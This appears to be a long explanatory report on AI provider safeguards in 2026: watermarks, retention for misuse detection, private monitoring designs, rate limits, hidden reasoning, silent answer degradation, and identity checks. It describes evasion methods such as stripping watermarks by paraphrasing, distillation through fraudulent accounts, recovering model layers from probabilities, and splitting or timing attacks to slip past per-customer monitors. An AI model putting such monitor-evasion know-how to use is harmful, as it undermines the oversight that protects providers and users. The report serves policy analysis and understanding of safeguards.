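Someone who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English gets a fully watermarked text, because Claude chose every English word. The detector correctly identifies Claude's involvement, but an editor who takes the watermark as proof of AI authorship is wrong. Non-native speakers probably need this kind of help more often, so a watermark can put them under suspicion even if the detector never makes a statistical error.

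Anthropic warns that a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. According to Cui, rewriting the text with another AI model generally removes the watermark. People who want to hide their use of AI can usually do so this way, so the watermark is more likely to remain in text from people with nothing to hide.

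### What a mark reveals about the writer

The green-list watermark can be used only to detect whether the mark is present, and it carries no message. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) therefore calls it a "zero-bit" scheme. Anthropic describes its own watermark in similar terms and says that nobody can use the mark or its key to identify a user, an organisation or a chat.

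Other watermark designs could identify the account that produced a text. Verma and colleagues mention multi-bit schemes, which use several lists or special codes to embed more information. Thirty-two bits would be enough to give more than four billion accounts a separate mark. That would help a company trace a fraudster who posts AI-written scams, but anyone with the detector could also identify a whistleblower who had used the chatbot to tidy up a leaked account. Embedding more information also requires a longer text or a stronger bias in word choice.

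Watermarks that identify a user's account would also make forgery more dangerous. Someone who forges a watermark that identifies only the model can make it look as if a company's model wrote the text. If every account had its own watermark, a forger could frame a particular person, who would have little chance of proving the detector wrong.

A watermark that carries no message doesn't guarantee anonymity if the provider keeps users' conversations. The mark identifies the company, which could then search its records for the text and find the account that received it. Dathathri and colleagues note that recognising AI text from stored outputs instead of a watermark raises privacy concerns, because the provider has to store and access all interactions. Watermarking doesn't require this, which is one of its main advantages for users.

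A watermark that doesn't identify the writer still reveals that they used AI, which some people would prefer to keep private. A person with dyslexia, for example, may not want an employer to know that AI corrects their letters. Content Credentials, which are attached to files, also raise privacy concerns. Claude's record only that Claude made or processed the file, but cameras and editing software use the same standard to record where a picture came from. A photographer in danger might need to remove that record, but doing so would also remove evidence that the picture is real.

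### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), on 2 December for older ones. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that the rules cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there.

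The mark is meant to identify content as AI-generated, which doesn't require identifying the user. According to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, the legal duty to mark content doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the meaning of what the user supplied. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude source code. A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, exempts free-form text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking.

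Anthropic goes further in some respects. It watermarks text for users worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The mark can also appear in code comments. Search Engine Journal notes that the company's help page mentions no way to opt out. By December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all its current models and several older ones, although six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings.

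A hidden mark doesn't by itself require a writer to tell readers anything, but separate rules require people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes, and to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hamit reports that checking only the spelling, grammar or formatting isn't enough. A freelance journalist who publishes an AI translation may therefore have to either review it properly or label it, and a label could drive readers away. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI generated it.

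Readers also need to know which tool to use, because each provider's detector recognises only watermarks made with that provider's key. In August, Google was marking text from the Gemini app and website, while OpenAI's published list of marked formats included images and audio but not text. Google had also named OpenAI and several other companies as partners in work on watermarks that work across systems. Until such watermarks exist, a reader who wants to know whether an AI wrote an article has to check it with every provider's detector, and even then can't identify text from models that leave no mark.

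## Does detecting misuse require keeping users' conversations?

AI companies keep conversations, linked to particular accounts, mainly to find misuse that no single request reveals. In 2026 many business customers objected to this practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system to search conversations for misuse without letting the company's own staff read them.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

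Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security researcher might ask either question, but together they may point to a planned attack.

Attackers may also send hundreds of slight variations of a blocked request in the hope that one works, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. Requests made with a stolen access key look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly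 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Combining requests from the same account makes attackers easier to detect. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 0.05%. If each request is independent evidence, five of them multiply the odds by 5^5, or 3,125, and the chance rises to about 24%. After seven, it is about 89%. In practice the evidence is weaker, because a security researcher also sends many such requests.

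The provider could delete each conversation and do this calculation with only a running score for the account. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that security software has used derived indicators like this for a generation. He adds that any system must keep some information to detect behaviour over time.

A score reveals much less about the user than a transcript does, but it is less useful. A company that keeps only scores can't look for earlier examples when it learns about a new type of attack. The scores may not show that two requests concerned the same target, and a reviewer has nothing to read when a user says an alert was a mistake.

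It is also unclear how long a provider needs to keep the records. Anthropic says only that it has to store them for a meaningful period, and Help Net Security points out that the company doesn't argue for 30 days specifically. An attacker can outwait any fixed period. If the provider keeps records for 30 days and the attacker leaves 31 days between steps, the software never has two steps to compare. But a six-step attack would then take about five months, and that delay offers some protection.

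### What providers keep and who can read it

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days when developers connect their own software to its models. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of safety classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for zero data retention instead.

Even zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI may hold some processed data from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to answer similar prompts faster. Some features, such as file storage, don't qualify for zero retention and keep data until the customer deletes it. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's settings. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable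 5.1*, advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

Anthropic's rules for its most capable models also set a 30-day retention period. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. When automated systems flag one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

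A false positive can therefore reduce a user's privacy even when it doesn't block anything. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the classifier flagged about 51,000, of which 98% were harmless. If that was one day's traffic and the provider kept every flagged request for two years, it would hold about 37 million of them, nearly all from legitimate users, and its reviewers could read any of them. Virologists and security researchers would be overrepresented among those users. The article also criticizes both companies for not having disclosed what they count as unsafe, which makes it hard for users to predict which conversations a reviewer might open.

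### How the dispute developed

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by 2 April 2026 the company had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it made 30-day retention a condition of using them, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention for older models, but had to turn on storage in any workspace where they wanted to use the new ones.

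Most users noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The objections came from organisations that had arranged for Anthropic not to store theirs. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to Willing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions.

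Banks, hospitals and law firms objected too. Willing writes that storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls storage by the provider only "awkward to sign off" under those rules. Help Net Security's account better fits this milder description. It reports that if Anthropic also held their data, these firms would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Those steps are slow and expensive, but needing them doesn't make the storage illegal.

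In an August risk report, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. It also predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, the monitoring system described earlier, which it was already testing with customers. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that these customers included Microsoft and Databricks.

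Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. Until that system was ready, the company let eligible customers use its strongest public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. These customers therefore had access for some months without the monitoring Anthropic had called essential. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they could use the models this way only in their own internal applications, the classifiers that check each request stayed on, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement.

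Anthropic may have judged that a bank's internal software was much less likely to be used in an attack than a developer's anonymous account. If so, the June rule was broader than security required. But the company may also have accepted more risk because it was losing customers.

Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Eligible organisations could use it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, with support for Microsoft's cloud to follow. OpenAI had begun introducing Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the system as an option for customers with zero data retention and cites the technical white paper the company had promised.

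### How the two systems work

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the usual classifiers check the customer's requests and the model answers as normal. The system then writes an encrypted record to the customer's own cloud storage, where it stays for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of these records for signs of a sophisticated attack.

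If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged conversations, but none of their text. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

OpenAI's system comes in two versions, which differ in who stores the content.

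| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content | The customer |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Type and severity of the suspected misuse | That there is an alert, with metadata but no prompts or answers |
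| Who investigates | The customer, who may choose to share content with OpenAI | The customer, who reports back to Anthropic |
| Main exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Uploaded files, results of batch jobs and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts |
| Availability at the end of November 2026 | Rollout began in September | Public beta for eligible organisations |

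In August, Gogia said the two companies differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. By November, Anthropic was also leaving the case with the customer.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new arrangement applies only to requests sent through one interface. It leaves out hosted agents, which could matter a great deal because an agent that works for hours on a company's documents may handle more confidential material than an employee who asks a few questions.

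Exame also reports that the customer's own staff can't read the safety records directly, because the system stores them in a protected format. One reason may be that the records can include the model's reasoning, which competitors could use for distillation. To investigate an alert, the security team presumably has to use the identification number to find the conversation in the company's other records. A company that keeps no other records might not be able to tell what its employee or agent had done.

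### What each side has to take on trust

Neither design hides the content from the provider's software. The DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. The monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to search it. The customer therefore has to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it does, and the provider can change the software in an update.

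OpenAI is testing a feature called Private Inference that could give customers technical protection as well as a promise of privacy. It uses confidential computing, in which a chip runs the model in an isolated area of memory that the machine's operators can't read. In a common version, called remote attestation, the chip produces a signed statement of which software it is running, and the customer's computer checks the statement before sending any data. If the provider changed the software without telling anyone, the check should fail. A safety classifier could run in the same isolated area and send out only its verdict.

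In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk abstract, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but he also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems they still face. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits found in a similar system at Meta, which could have let a malicious server identify users who were supposed to be anonymous. Customers can learn about such flaws only if someone outside the company looks for them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared.

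The provider also has to trust the customer, especially about false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that having a person read flagged conversations helps confirm real misuse and clear mistakes. Because attackers are rare, most flagged accounts will probably belong to legitimate users, and a reviewer who could read the conversations could clear many of them. A provider that receives only the type and severity of the suspected misuse has to suspend legitimate accounts, let some attackers continue or trust the customers' reports.

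OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant content. This helps a company whose records show it did nothing wrong, but the company has to give up some of the privacy it wanted from the system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

Privacy may also make false positives harder to reduce. Anthropic reduced its biology fallbacks by retraining the classifier on new data, but it has promised not to train classifiers on the content that customers store under the new system. If the classifier repeatedly mistakes a hospital's normal work for an attack, Anthropic's engineers may never see an example unless the hospital chooses to share one.

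Separate storage probably also makes some attacks harder to detect. Someone who has stolen access keys from five companies can spread an attack across all of them. If the software scans each company's records separately, it will find only a fifth of the attack in each. Anthropic could still compare the alerts, but only if each part was suspicious enough to trigger one. Separate scans should, however, prevent the kind of leak that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated, in which a filter that compares different users' requests lets one user learn about another's.

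### When the customer is the attacker

A company has every reason to investigate an alert about a thief with a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. But if the company itself is carrying out the attack, it learns from the alert that it has been detected and which kinds of behaviour the software detects. It can then report that nothing is wrong. It might also try to delete or withhold records, so the software needs a way to detect missing ones.

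The provider receives an alert too and can close the account. OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read any of that customer's content that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives an attacker time to stop or move to another service. That may be enough if OpenAI mainly wants the attack to stop, but it makes the attacker's earlier activity harder to investigate.

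Such cases should be uncommon as long as the companies offer these systems only to approved customers. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 businesses, including large banks, which would have a lot to lose by attacking anyone. The danger would grow if the companies extended the systems to many small firms they knew little about. Small firms may also find the systems less useful, because each customer needs staff who can investigate the alerts.

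These arrangements protect a company's secrets from the AI provider, but they don't necessarily keep employees' conversations private from their employer. Under the June rule, a reviewer at Anthropic might have read an employee's flagged conversation. Now a colleague in the security department may read it instead. An employee who had asked about a medical problem might prefer that a stranger read it. Many employers can already see what staff do on work accounts, but an alert draws their attention to the flagged conversation.

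### Why consumers don't have this choice

OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on ordinary ChatGPT accounts, even paid ones, and Private Safety Processing doesn't change that. Anthropic's new system is also only for organisations. If someone deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If a user lets the company train on their conversations, it may keep them for up to five years in a form meant not to identify anyone.

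The difference has practical causes. Most people don't have a cloud storage account with its own encryption keys, and many want the service to save their old conversations. More importantly, the new systems need someone other than the suspected user to investigate an alert. A company's security team can do this, but when an individual's account causes an alert, the only person on the customer's side is the suspect.

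A provider could still offer individuals a version in which it stored encrypted conversations, the user held the key, and software sent the provider only an alert when it detected possible misuse. The provider would then have to either decide whether to close the account without reading the conversation or ask the user to unlock it. If many alerts were false, it would end up closing innocent people's accounts or regularly asking them to hand over private conversations.

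Businesses also have more influence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites a report that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. When large customers refused to use Fable 5, Anthropic changed its policy within three months. Individual subscribers have no comparable way to negotiate, although their conversations may concern their health, marriages or legal problems.

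### What courts and the police can obtain

A provider that stores conversations for security can't guarantee that no one will use them for anything else. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. The order affected people who had no part in the case and were not suspected of misuse.

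According to the DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data. This is the clearest practical difference between having no records and promising not to misuse them. A 30-day retention period protects users less than it seems to, because a court can extend it after a conversation has taken place.

If the records are moved to the customer's storage, a court or the police would probably approach the customer first, who could then contest the demand. But neither AI company had said whether someone suing the provider could also obtain them. The position is even less clear when OpenAI stores the encrypted content. Its documentation rules out human review "unless required by applicable law", while its August announcement says that staff don't have the keys. The exception may refer mainly to images that OpenAI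 has to report. If it is broader, OpenAI would need the customer's cooperation or some other way to decrypt the content.

Providers sometimes have to report users without waiting for a demand. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images even for customers with zero retention. Automatic scanning can therefore lead to a report about a particular user even under the strictest privacy setting the company offers. Accurate human review matters because a false positive has far worse consequences than a refused request.

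### Whether logging makes people ask less

Some legitimate users may decide not to ask a question if they know that the provider will keep it. Some organisations reacted this way in 2026. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5, the ARC Prize Foundation cancelled a test, and the DeepLearning.AI article reports that many other businesses declined to use the model. But these decisions are weak evidence about individuals, because a bank's lawyers, for example, may forbid a service because of a contract even if no employee would have hesitated to use it.

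It is hard to measure how often logging discourages people from asking questions, because unasked questions leave no record. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot about a stigmatised illness, and a new logging policy discourages 5% of them. The provider would see 5,000 fewer people asking, but a school holiday or a competitor's new model could cause the same fall. Researchers could compare questions on sensitive subjects with questions on ordinary ones, such as recipes, before and after the change. They would also need a similar group of users whom the change did not affect.

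Anthropic's June rule nearly created those conditions, since it changed the policy for some business customers and not for others. However, Anthropic had not stored the affected customers' earlier conversations. It could count their requests before and after the rule, but to compare the subjects of those requests it would have to rely on any classifier results it had kept. Surveys could help, although people don't always know what they would have asked.

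Logging may have the benefit of deterring attackers too, but it matters whether it deters them more than it deters everyone else. A careful attacker can use a stolen account or run an open-weight model that keeps no logs for anyone else to read. Someone worried about an embarrassing symptom is less likely to know how to do either, and may not ask at all.

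## Who pays for rate limits, withheld outputs and identity checks?

Monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun. Providers can make misuse slower and more expensive from the start by limiting how much each account can ask, hiding technical details of the answers, or checking who the user is. These measures don't require software to recognise a harmful request, so they affect harmless work too. They most hinder people who need unusually heavy access, study the models themselves, or can't easily prove who they are.

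### Rate limits and the price of an account

Copying a model by distillation takes a large number of its answers. If a copier needs a million and each account may send 1,000 requests a day, one account would take 1,000 days, but 500 accounts would take two. An honest user who needs 5,000 answers a day, perhaps to catalogue a museum's letters, reaches the limit every day with four-fifths of the work undone. That user could open five accounts, but this may break the provider's terms, and it looks like what a copier would do.

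In general, sending N requests in d days under a daily limit of L takes

N/(L × d)

accounts. At $1 per account, the 500 accounts cost the copier $500. Halving the limit raises that to $1,000, which would not deter a company, and it also stops honest users who send between 500 and 1,000 requests a day. If an identity check made each false account cost $50 instead, the copier would pay $25,000 and nobody's limit would change. A rate limit is therefore only as strong as the provider's control over new accounts.

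In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's own figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges over the whole campaign, less than one day's allowance in the example. This suggests that a daily cap achieves little by itself. A cap can still help with detection because it forces the copier to open many accounts, and thousands of accounts that behave alike may be easier to notice than a few busy ones.

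Rate limits work best against attacks that need many requests, such as recovering cryptographic keys from an output filter, but do nothing to stop misuse that needs only one answer.

### Limits that money can lift

Many limits exist to control costs. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it let many subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits. If users can pay to continue, the limit probably exists because the model is expensive to run. Someone well-funded who wants to copy the model can pay too, so such a limit mostly stops people without much money.

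Paying more does not remove a security limit. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to its less restricted cybersecurity service. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered up to $50,000 in credits per research project but still restricted people working in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models.

### Hidden probabilities and hidden reasoning

Providers can also limit what each answer reveals. Some let developers see some of the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use these probabilities to recover part of the model. They come from scores that the model computes for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers. With enough scores, an attacker can work out how long that list is and what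 the model's last layer does with it. The researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

One layer is a small part of a model and would not have been enough to run a copy. But people with no interest in copying a model use the same numbers to measure its confidence. A company can send the least certain answers to a person for checking, and a researcher can test whether answers given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time.

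Researchers who can't see a model's output probabilities have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Estimating one probability to within 3 percentage points can take about 1,000 requests instead of one. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a study of 200 questions would take 200 days. Someone copying the model by distillation loses less, because they can train on the text of the answers alone.

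Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers hide it. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The full text helps someone copying the model because it shows how the model reached an answer. Customers pay for the hidden text but can't read it. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its developer has to look for the cause in a summary that may leave out the mistake.

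Hiding a model's full reasoning also deprives safety researchers of evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which matters to anyone trying to catch a model planning something harmful. Outsiders would need the full text to check this. Hiding the text gives only partial protection. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of getting Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

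### Fable 5's silent safeguard

For two days in June 2026, Anthropic had a policy of making some of Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card's description of the policy. It targeted "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the largest language models or designing the chips they run on. To weaken an answer, Anthropic's software could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or apply a small set of modified parameters.

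The silent measure targeted only AI development. The original card lists Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation with the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, whose effects users could see. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the silent version as a switch to a less capable model. But according to the card, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, so that description fits only the later version.

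Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the affected share of requests could have been much higher. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

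They would also have struggled to notice the safeguard's effect. Suppose the model normally fails 10% of a team's tasks, and the safeguard alters 3% of the team's requests and makes 60% of those fail. The overall failure rate rises only to 11.5%, so the engineers would probably blame their own code. About one failure in six would involve an altered request, but the engineers couldn't tell which ones. Teams whose requests were never altered would also have reason to doubt their results.

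Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called Anthropic's policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who found it "shockingly hostile". Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had instead kept full access for itself and restricted everyone else, which Howard thought would advance the frontier and also concentrate power. Howard does not want to slow AI development himself, so he was judging the policy by Anthropic's own aim.

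Anthropic's stated concern, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was narrower than the one Howard answered. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Only someone who already trusts Anthropic's safeguards more than its rivals' would accept that as a reason for the company to exempt itself.

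Anthropic also explained why it had kept the measure secret, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning disappears. Making the safeguard robust against this takes time and usually requires a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

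The argument is sound but incomplete, because the harm depends on how much each person loses as well as how many people a safeguard affects. A user who sees a fallback can try another model at once. If 1,000 visible fallbacks delay users by five minutes each, users lose about 83 hours. If 100 silently degraded answers waste half a working day each, they lose 400 hours. Secrecy may also have been least effective against its intended targets. A rival laboratory can run Fable 5 on problems it has already solved and measure any drop in quality, while a student working alone probably can't.

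Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after the launch, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. The company revised the system card on 11 June and removed the 0.03% estimate from its description of the safeguard. If Anthropic was right that visible safeguards have to be broader, the figure is probably higher now.

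The restriction itself remained in place. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

Anthropic also reports that early prototypes of the silent version made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which looked like distress. The company treats this as a possible concern for the model's welfare. The version it launched did not increase these apparent signs of distress.

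### The suspension of 12 June

One day after revising the card, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. It did so because the US export controls applied immediately to foreign nationals, both abroad and inside the United States, and it could not check users' nationality. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and stayed offline for 19. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June.

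The order applied by nationality, so it covered a French engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris, and knowing users' locations would not have helped. Ordinary identity checks might not have been enough either. *Identity verification on Claude* lists driving licences among the documents Anthropic accepts, and these do not usually prove nationality. For business accounts, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each employee who used the model.

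If the company had already collected everyone's passport details, US citizens with passports could have kept their access to the model, but everyone else would still have lost it. The rule lasted 18 days, and preparing for it this way would have required millions of people to hand over their passport details.

### Who can pass the checks

Anthropic and OpenAI now use identity checks to loosen their cybersecurity filters for approved users, many of whom apply because a filter wrongly blocked their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* currently has three tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of the Daybreak product line, has two.

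| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Identity or business check, secure sign-in |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing, background checks |
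| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and adults with paid accounts | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security testing, vulnerability research | Organisations | Case-by-case approval |

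The conditions favour established organisations. Without an official accreditation or similar credential, a small penetration-testing firm needs at least a year's registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work before it can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's lowest tier still includes its strongest Mythos models, while OpenAI's keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

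Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic can reject organisations whose main business isn't cyber defence or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A competent defender can therefore be rejected because of the country it works in. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it excludes under-18s, some of whom look for software flaws for rewards.

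Approval doesn't automatically cover work for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service a firm sells, and it does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can give the model their own instructions. OpenAI bans customer-facing use and refers firms that want it to a partner programme. Small businesses that hire outside help because they have no security staff may therefore be slow to benefit.

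Approved organisations can lose access over small mistakes. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, a company using the developer console that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, so one extra person can interrupt the work of 75 colleagues. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, so a team that waits until an attack has begun to apply may get its answer too late. Red Team reviews have a two-week target but have taken longer because of demand.

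Mistakes in the checks can be hard to correct. After OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, it removed the affected people from Daybreak Blue and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The filters may still block legitimate work by approved users of both programmes.

Biologists have waited longer than security professionals for wider access. Anthropic promised this access to vetted researchers, then enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic now describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos 5.2 model is available to vetted organisations, so a biologist who works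 alone might be excluded.

Neither company has said how many honest applicants fail or give up. A high pass rate could be misleading because it ignores people who never apply. For example, if 7,000 of 10,000 professionals blocked by a filter apply for verification and 90% of those applicants pass, the provider can report a 90% pass rate while 3,700 people remain blocked.

### What applicants hand over

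An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical, government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry and compares it with the document. Anthropic refuses photocopies, temporary paper documents and digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, so someone whose government issues only a digital ID can't pass. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

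The company Persona collects and holds the images from Anthropic's identity checks. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them, train models on them or share them for marketing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process also includes a government ID check.

The documents can still leak when a contractor holds them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. The contractor was not Persona. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, but The Next Web reports that Discord dropped the company after users objected.

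A face is much harder to replace than a stolen password. A leak from a cybersecurity programme could also be worse than one from a chat service. Red Team applicants may submit the names of team leaders and redacted reports of internal tests, and most members have to let the provider keep their conversations. By combining these records, an attacker could learn who protects a bank and which weaknesses they have been studying.

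Stronger account security can also shut out the account's owner. Someone who loses every registered security key but still has a recovery key must wait 48 hours before regaining access to an OpenAI account. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account for good. This is probably justified for a programme that unlocks dangerous capabilities, because a recovery process that helps a forgetful owner can also help a thief.

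### Testing a model from outside

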